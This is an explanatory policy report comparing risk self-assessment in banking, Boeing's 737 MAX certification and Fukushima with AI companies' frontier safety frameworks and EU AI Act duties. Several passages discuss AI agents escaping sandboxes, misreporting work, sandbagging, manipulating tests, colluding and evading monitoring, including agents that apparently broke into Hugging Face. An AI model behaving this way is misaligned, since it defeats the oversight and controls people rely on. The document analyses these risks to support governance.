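Regulators can check a bank's estimates much faster when the bank trades securities. Banks report their value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The regulator multiplies a version of this figure by at least three to set the capital requirement. If the figure is right, a bank's losses will exceed it an average of 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days.

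*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often losses at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks exceeded the banks' own risk figures between 2002 and 2013. This is a fair test because a bank that takes big risks should report a big figure, and exceed it no more often than a cautious bank does. The banks overstated their risk in good times, averaging only 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006, and understated it during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when they averaged 1.52. The average for the whole period was 0.54, which looks excellent because these errors offset each other.

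Because any model might fail in a crisis, Begley and colleagues controlled for whatever affected all banks in the same quarter, and for each bank's usual number of breaches. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, which brought the total to about three times the normal number. They calculate that such a bank was understating its risk by roughly 20%, though this figure depends on simplifying assumptions. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed reliable reports, the same fall in capital went with more than four extra breaches.

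Weakly capitalised banks might also have had worse models. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the penalty rules, under which a bank with five or more breaches in a year faces extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with three or fewer breaches in the past nine months could still expect to avoid these penalties. A bank with four to eight probably could not, so it had less to lose from reporting another low figure. In the next quarter, the first group averaged 0.28 breaches and the second 2.38. Among banks with two to seven recent breaches, whose models were presumably more alike, the averages were still 0.50 and 2.48. The evidence is thin because only 24 of the 445 observations were in the group with four to eight breaches.

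*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks in the same syndicate.

These studies meet much of the test for a systematic problem. The bias recurred across banks, it was worst for the least likely defaults, and expert supervision didn't remove it. But the banks underestimated risks they had listed, which is less serious than omitting them, and even the rarest of these defaults happened often enough to be counted. Value at risk, even when reported correctly, also doesn't show how much a bank could lose on the one day in a hundred when losses exceed it.

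### Boeing and the "major" hazard

Under American certification rules, an aircraft maker lists possible failures and classes each by its effects: minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how unlikely the failure must be and how thoroughly the maker must analyse it. Putting a failure in too low a class can therefore remove several controls at once.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it could make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's work but was unlikely to destroy it. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes a finding that this classification spared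 Boeing two detailed analyses, which it needed only for hazardous or catastrophic failures. One traces the effects of each possible component failure, and the other traces an accident back to its causes.

The aircraft had two of the sensors, but MCAS acted on a reading from just one. A catastrophic classification should have ruled out this design, because US guidance does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, later listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue in its *737 RTS Summary* (2022), a review of the aircraft's return to service.

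Boeing chose the "major" class because it expected pilots to notice the movement and correct it. Aircraft makers commonly assumed, based on FAA guidance, that a pilot needs one second to recognise a problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds. Without correction, MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. It could also start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected the movement.

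Boeing tested its expectation in a simulator. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. A faulty sensor would also have set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so a real crew would have faced several confusing problems instead of the one clear problem given to the simulator pilots. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same hazard class.

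On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 the following March. Boeing's expectation of pilots had some basis, since the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. But the design did little to protect passengers if a crew responded differently. Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirlineRatings, concluded that the assumptions about pilots "turned out to be incorrect". The hazard class was only one cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors.

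The FAA saw only pieces of this. It later asked experts from its own staff, the US space agency NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine the certification. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS changed, and that information about it had reached separate groups in fragments. Boeing hadn't identified MCAS as subject to the rule on equipment used by pilots, so nobody assessed it under that rule. A draft flight manual described MCAS but later versions did not, and the FAA board responsible for training was not fully aware of it. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The experts believed that if FAA engineers had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded an analysis that revealed the danger.

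A stricter class might not have been enough. Boeing did class an MCAS failure as hazardous for flight outside the normal range, which limited its probability to one in 10 million. But Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying outside the normal range, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard industry approach.

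The FAA was also partly responsible for the error. The experts could find no studies that supported the decades-old pilot reaction times in its guidance, and research with airline pilots had found much longer times. Boeing made the classification, but the guidance would have misled any other manufacturer that relied on it.

### Fukushima and the height of the wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, chose which earthquakes to plan for, and this set the design tsunami, the highest wave the plant had to withstand. In the 1960s the figure was 3.1 metres, based on a tsunami that had crossed the Pacific from Chile. TEPCO raised it to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The method relied mainly on earthquakes in the historical record, and many members of the committee that developed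 it worked for power companies.

Also in 2002, a Japanese government body for earthquake research concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance for any one section of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly one in 500 a year. Regulators in many countries expect nuclear plants to withstand natural events as rare as one in 10,000 a year. But the body later rated its confidence in the estimate as fairly low, which gave TEPCO an argument for waiting.

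In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake would produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. A separate calculation, based on an earthquake in the year 869, gave about 9 metres. Managers decided not to change the plant yet and to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further.

As long as the official tsunami estimate was 6 metres, ground at 10 metres was considered safe from flooding. TEPCO therefore had no formal need to build a higher sea wall, waterproof the basements that held most of the emergency generators and electrical panels, or prepare to lose all power at several reactors at once. On 11 March 2011, water reached about 14 or 15 metres around the older reactors and flooded the basements, and three reactors melted down.

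Japan's parliamentary investigation found in 2012 that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all power, and that the regulator had not ordered TEPCO to fix this. TEPCO did not give the regulator its most alarming tsunami estimate, 15.7 metres, until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

Acting on the estimate might not have saved the plant. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, reasoning that the real tsunami was much larger than the predicted one and came from other directions as well, so a wall designed for the prediction would probably have failed. Watertight rooms and generators on higher ground would have depended less on an accurate prediction.

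### The selection problem

Investigators study cases where something failed, so they will nearly always find a risk estimate that was too low, whoever made it. Suppose firms assess 1,000 hazards and get 50 badly wrong, while regulators assess another 1,000 and get 100 badly wrong. If one bad estimate in ten leads to a disaster, there will be five disasters under self-assessment and ten under the regulators. Someone who read only the five reports about firms would find a bad estimate in every one and might conclude that firms can't judge their own risks, although they made half as many bad estimates as the regulators.

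The successes therefore matter as much as the failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the FAA's certification process with a major part in keeping fatal airliner crashes to about one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. In Japan, another company had built the Onagawa nuclear plant almost 15 metres above the sea. The plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. Both companies had the same regulator and much the same rules, which suggests that the Fukushima accident resulted from TEPCO's poor judgement and not only from its freedom to judge the risk itself.

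Disasters have also happened under fixed rules. In 1912, British law set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, in a table that stopped at 10,000 tons. The Titanic, at more than 46,000 tons, carried more boats than the law required but had seats for only about half the people on board. Britain moved from detailed offshore rules to safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low regulatory risk weights made mortgage-backed securities so attractive to banks that these securities endangered the whole financial system.

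The study of German loans largely avoids the selection problem, because it includes loans that borrowers repaid and has a comparison group of estimates that didn't affect capital requirements. It can show that firms understate risk when a low estimate saves them money. The Boeing and Fukushima cases show that one early judgement can prevent later checks, and that a regulator may hold part of the evidence without being able to use it. They can't show how often firms understate risk to save money, or even that money was the reason in these two cases.

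### Can these cases tell us about loss of control?

All of these hazards were better understood than loss of control of an AI system. Banks had years of records of defaults, engineers knew that sensors break, and sand deposits in Japan showed that a great tsunami had struck in 869. AI developers and regulators have no comparable record, so they can more easily make optimistic guesses or honest mistakes than a bank can. A regulator might also copy a poor number into a rule for everybody, as the FAA did with its reaction times.

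The banks' incentive to underestimate risk applies only partly to AI developers. A German bank could automatically hold less capital whenever it lowered a risk estimate. A developer has a similar incentive if a low risk score lets it skip an expensive safeguard or release a model sooner. If nothing depends on the score, the developer has less reason to understate the risk, but the score also doesn't protect anyone.

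Researchers could repeat the banking test for AI behaviour that happens often enough to be counted. A developer could record in advance how often it expects its agents to leave their sandboxes or misreport their work, then compare those estimates with what happens. The comparison would show whether the estimates are too low on average, and whether they fall as a release date approaches.

Unbiased estimates would not always change the decision, however. The hypothetical coding firm put its risk at one in 10,000 a year and accepted anything below one in 1,000. If it had underestimated the risk by a factor of nine, as the German banks did for their safest loans, the corrected figure would be nine in 10,000. That is just under the limit, so the firm would still accept a risk that could kill 100,000 people.

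## Which severe risks do AI companies' own frameworks leave out?

Most leading AI developers name loss of control, or something close to it, in their frontier safety frameworks. They say much less about how much of that risk they would accept and how they would reduce it. Hardly any company commits to looking for severe risks that aren't already on its list.

These frameworks are a fairer test of self-scoping than ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because each company writes its framework specifically about severe risks and publishes it. Many stem from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies promised to publish such frameworks.

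### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The study could not cover companies without a published framework. These included six that had signed the Seoul commitments, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed.

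The criteria cover four areas, each counting for a quarter of the total score. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and 25% for a partial treatment with few details. Fuller treatments score 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will" because outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise to consider something. Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

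| Company | Overall | Governance | Controls | Analysis and tolerance | Finding risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
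| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of each combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary framework that gets the highest score any company got on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do.

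That is probably right, but 54% may be too high as an estimate of what is feasible. The scores involve judgement, and taking the highest of twelve tends to select the most generous score. If each framework had a one-in-four chance of getting 50% on some criterion, the top score would be at least 50% about 97% of the time. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the leading five developers. As the study acknowledges, a company with less capable models may find it easy to promise safeguards that it doesn't expect to need soon.

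The low totals are also less damning because the benchmark adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which had decades to develop them. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, is also the lead author of the proposal behind the benchmark. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

More importantly, the scores measure documents, not practice. A company could be more careful than its published framework suggests, or less. For example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not whether it is any good, so a company could score well for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

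Rankings depend heavily on what the scorers count. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at much more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Gaps in nearly all twelve documents are much better evidence than small differences between companies.

### Which risks are on the list?

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk. The most common are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. The study includes AI systems that do AI research by themselves under loss of control.

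Companies rarely explain why they left a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their omissions. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a risk, but they don't say which criterion each omitted risk fails.

Cohere did explain why it excluded autonomy and self-replication, along with radiological and nuclear risks. It said that studies of how likely these are to cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and that they often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about or a developed way to test for it.

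This is a fair description of the research, but it doesn't make the risk small. Cohere could have argued that its own models were too limited to act autonomously in dangerous ways, and others could have checked that claim. By its actual reasoning, any developer, even one with the most capable model in the world, could leave the risk out until researchers had better methods.

Oddly, Cohere also got the highest score, 75%, for prioritising the most severe and probable risks. It had the clearest procedure, in which staff identify possible risks and then assess their likelihood and severity. Such a procedure works well for risks that people know how to estimate, but it can leave out others even when staff apply it carefully.

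A long list of risks doesn't guarantee safeguards against them either. OpenAI received the best score for coverage, 63%, partly because it separately lists long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards. But it put all four in its research categories, which mainly lead to further study. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misaligned models. Its author still thought the 2025 framework was much better than the old one, which had a single sentence on alignment.

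The frameworks' biggest gap is risks that nobody has thought of. Nine companies scored 0% on committing to search for new kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Meta does more. Once a model is in use, it holds workshops with experts and promises to design new tests for the threats they identify, but it doesn't say how often.

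In its first framework, a beta version, OpenAI said that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to find new ones. The 2025 version no longer includes that workstream, although its list is presumably not exhaustive either.

### How much risk is acceptable?

None of the twelve companies states a limit that combines probability with severity, though several describe the harm they want to avoid. The best score on this criterion was 10%.

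| Company | How it describes unacceptable harm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | An acceptable probability |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | An acceptable probability; any limit for loss of control |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk | An acceptable probability |
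| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of these words; any acceptance criteria for misalignment |

OpenAI's definition is hard to use as a limit because it doesn't include a probability. Suppose a model might cause 5,000 deaths. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death every 200 years, but if it is one in 100, the toll is 50 deaths a year. The definition covers both cases and doesn't specify whether the company would accept either.

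Google DeepMind's framework exempts misalignment from its acceptance criteria. The framework uses "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. The company says it doesn't attach explicit criteria to the misalignment levels because they are "exploratory and intended for illustration only". A model could therefore reach one of these levels without breaching any limit the company had set.

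There is a decent argument for this, since a made-up number might be worse than none. But an acceptance criterion doesn't have to be a number. Google DeepMind described a condition it would like to establish, roughly that a model can't effectively pursue its own goals in ways that escape monitoring. It could have used that as its criterion and treated the risk as unacceptable whenever it couldn't show that the condition held.

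### Risk measured against competitors

Several companies judge their own risk partly by what competitors do. In the versions that SaferAI scored, OpenAI and Anthropic could both consider competitors' safeguards when deciding whether their own were adequate. Anthropic said that if a rival developed a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, the extra risk from Anthropic's model "would be small" and it might lower its required safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025. Meta's strictest response applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read literally, that excludes any attack that another company's model could also enable.

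The reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from one unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds less danger than the first did.

It works much less well for loss of control. A rival's uncontrollable model doesn't make anyone else's model safer. If two companies each have an independent 1% yearly chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, so the second company nearly doubles the risk. Applying a clause the same way to both kinds of risk will underestimate the second company's contribution.

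Relative standards can also let the accepted risk rise over time. If every new release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, ten releases at that limit raise the accepted risk to about 2.6 times its original level, and each company can truthfully say that it added only a little. On the other hand, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to competitors who take fewer precautions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may need some way to coordinate.

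### Controls against loss of control

The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, the lowest for any kind of control. OpenAI did best with 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less.

For comparison, Amazon scored 74% on preventing theft of its models. Its framework includes nearly three pages on security, with particular encryption standards. The best score for safeguards against misuse was 40%. The companies can evidently write specific commitments about theft and misuse.

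The frameworks mostly describe research when the threat might be the model itself. OpenAI listed five properties it would want to establish, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but gave no measurable tests for them. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but didn't explain how. Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches".

Stelling and colleagues suggest a distinction between practices that companies haven't adopted and practices that may not exist yet. The best available governance practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%, because banks and airlines have long known how to run risk committees. The best available practices for analysing risk would score only 39%. Controls against loss of control seem closer to risk analysis than to governance, since researchers still disagree about what would work against a deceptive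 model.

But some useful controls did exist, such as isolated test environments, logs, and the automated reviewer that OpenAI already used in its products. A framework could have specified which of these would apply to every agent with access to tools, including agents in tests.

Companies' commitments to halt development are also weak. No company scored above 50% when the study assessed whether they had a clear policy for doing so if safeguards fall short. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company to judge whether the risks are material, whether they are unjustifiable, and whether to shut the system down.

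### What the companies have changed

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and most of the leading ones have. The table covers revisions between 2023 and mid-2026.

| Revision | Added or strengthened | Dropped or loosened | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards against misalignment during internal use | Persuasion; tests of fine-tuned models; the search for new risks | Focus on risks that meet its five criteria |
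| xAI, February to August 2025 | | A firm promise that outsiders would test its safeguards; immediate notice to law enforcement | None that SaferAI found clear |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | | Numerical benchmarks for some thresholds; a promise to update safety cases; the names of its oversight bodies | None that SaferAI found clear |
| OpenAI, new governance framework (May 2026) | Harmful manipulation; loss of control, with three tiers | | Legal requirements |
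| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.4 (May 2025 to July 2026) | A separate threshold for misaligned systems; regular risk reports | The promise to pause whatever rivals do; radiological and nuclear thresholds | A pause by one developer could make the world less safe |

SaferAI's comparison of the xAI and Google DeepMind versions lists changes that lowered their scores, so it can't show whether either framework became worse overall. Still, some of the changes are hard to see as improvements. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version keeps "substantially" but drops the example. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places, and its final version of August 2025 dropped the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had already exceeded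 the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

A company can weaken its framework without weakening its practice, and it may do so because it has learned that an old commitment was a bad one. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. Anthropic keeps a public log of such changes and its reasons for them (Anthropic, 2026), so outsiders can at least dispute those reasons.

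### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic has made the largest documented retreat. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise.

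The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

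Anthropic's policy now has a separate threshold for misaligned AI. Previously, whether Anthropic had to make a case about misalignment depended on how well its models could do AI research. The new threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and act covertly. The policy recommends that all companies in the industry make a strong argument that such systems won't commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Suggested measures include code review, monitoring, limits on what models can access inside the company, and tests of whether a model could sabotage something unnoticed.

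Anthropic itself promises to report on how its models behave, how it monitors them and how large the overall risk is. It expects to meet the recommended standard, but won't guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". This caveat is honest, but it makes the promise weakest when models can manipulate their tests, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

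Anthropic has tightened its rules on using competitors to justify its decisions. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to alert the public to the danger. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is relatively small.

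Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

SaferAI scored version 2.2, so its 34% does not directly measure the current policy. The current version would probably score higher on loss of control, because it names some controls for it, and lower on pausing.

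### OpenAI's two frameworks

Some critics objected when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained about a different change, which was that the company no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though Fortune reports that he was happy overall to see an update.

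OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories when it was free to choose them. A year later, it covered the risk again under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference, in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, a document written for regulators. The framework gives few specifics. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

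The same document is slightly better on risk tolerance than what SaferAI found. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't publish the probability it would accept.

OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control show how hard it is to define this risk in terms of tests. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods. In the top tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI's evaluations might well place a model from either of these tiers too low, so the company needs its policy of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. The tiers also describe what a single model can do, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on discoveries by hundreds of others.

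OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates to 2023, and the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the incident. The existing framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

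In the meantime, OpenAI introduced controls that the framework lacked. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring system alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before this rule was introduced, staff had let an ExploitGym run continue after a security alert.

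In late September, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those British offshore operators must make. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and says the company is working on a framework to codify the practice.

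### Is the omission systematic?

Self-scoping doesn't always hide improbable, severe risks, since several of these companies listed loss of control before a law required it. By April 2025, before the European and Californian duties on frontier developers took effect, OpenAI had categories for sandbagging and for undermining safeguards, and Anthropic had tied automated AI research to stronger protections. The companies were under some pressure, because they had already made promises in Seoul and could see European legislation coming, but nobody had given them a list of risks that included sandbagging.

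Anthropic has also acted before its own rules required it to. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold that would require a case about misalignment. But it found that reaching the threshold was increasingly hard to rule out, and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

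Low probability alone doesn't explain what the companies leave out. An AI-assisted biological attack is also improbable and very severe, yet it gets some of the most detailed thresholds and safeguards in these documents. Companies can measure how much a model helps with laboratory work and block dangerous requests, and the attacker would be an outsider. To address loss of control, a developer would have to treat its own product as the adversary, and it has few agreed tests for doing so.

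A shortage of methods would explain vague controls, but not why companies are also vague about commitments that need no new science. For example, any company could promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, yet all twelve scored 0% on this. A company also doesn't need better tests to say who can stop a release, or to promise to keep its safeguards when a rival has none. Incentives seem a likelier explanation for these gaps, since a company that makes such promises mostly gives up freedom to act.

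Companies can close these gaps, however. Anthropic now promises that when it commissions a full external review of a risk report, the reviewers may publish their criticisms, including those of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

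## What do current laws require firms to cover?

The main European and Californian rules for the largest AI developers both name loss of control, so it is hard for these firms to leave it off their lists of risks. Firms still largely decide how much of the risk to accept, and they choose most of the controls. The rules differ more in enforcement. European officials can test a model and order it off the market, while California mainly holds a company to its own published promises.

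### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, these companies must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from cyberattack. A systemic risk is one that is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Article 55 does not list these risks or set a limit on their probability or severity. On its own, it would leave a company almost as much choice as ISO/IEC 42001 does, except that a regulator can reject what the company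 chooses.

The Code of Practice adds most of the detail. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting its duties. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

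### Which risks a signatory must assess

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess the Code's four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Even if loss of control seems improbable, a developer must write scenarios for how it could happen, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The chapter mentions deception and power-seeking as possible causes.

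Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then list possible risks, taking into account past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. Finally, they decide which of these meet the legal definition of a systemic risk.

This last decision gives a firm some room to leave things out, but the chapter also lists many possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, its ability to evade oversight, and "colluding" with other AI systems. A developer that worked through the list would at least have had to consider agents cooperating against its controls, as hundreds did in the Hugging Face break-in. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

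All of this is much more than the companies had promised in their own frameworks, few of which mentioned looking for new kinds of risk. Signatories must also describe their search in a report to the AI Office, so an official who thinks of a risk missing from the report can ask why they didn't find it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The developer must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate a model's capabilities or safeguards that a model gets around. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the developer may not proceed until it has fixed the problem.

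CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their acceptable level of risk but must fix it in advance. That makes it harder to change the level after a bad result. A developer can still update its framework, but must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Capability tiers also avoid one fault of the risk matrix. The hypothetical coding firm accepted the risk of losing control of its agent because staff rated that risk at the lowest likelihood score. With a capability tier, the firm would have to act once the agent could do certain things, however unlikely staff thought a disaster was. The matrix is still allowed, though. One of the chapter's examples of a risk estimate combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

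The chapter does not limit how high developers may set the tiers. A developer could set its first serious tier for loss of control at a level that only a very dangerous model would reach, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the developer's justification was inadequate. The tiers also depend on measurements that a deceptive model could distort. The chapter requires test methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, but such methods are still immature.

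### Required and optional controls

Developers must use "appropriate" safety measures. The chapter gives examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring outputs and releasing a model in stages, but none is compulsory.

The security measures are more specific and include strong encryption of model weights, background checks on staff, software that detects intruders, and sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. A developer may replace a listed measure only with another that achieves the same objective. The chapter also counts AI models among the insider threats. For loss of control, a developer therefore has little choice about whether to guard against escape, but can largely choose how to deal with a model that misreports its work.

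The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. It makes less sense for a model that might escape by itself, because the escaped model could add to any damage the better one does.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to evaluate these models since 2 August 2026, according to the EU AI Act's published timetable. Article 92 of the Act allows it to test a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and to appoint independent experts to help. Article 93 allows it to request mitigation measures after an evaluation raises serious concern, or to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

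The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, lets officials ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights. They can require the company to switch off logs that would record the officials' activity, so that the company doesn't learn the tests. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law.

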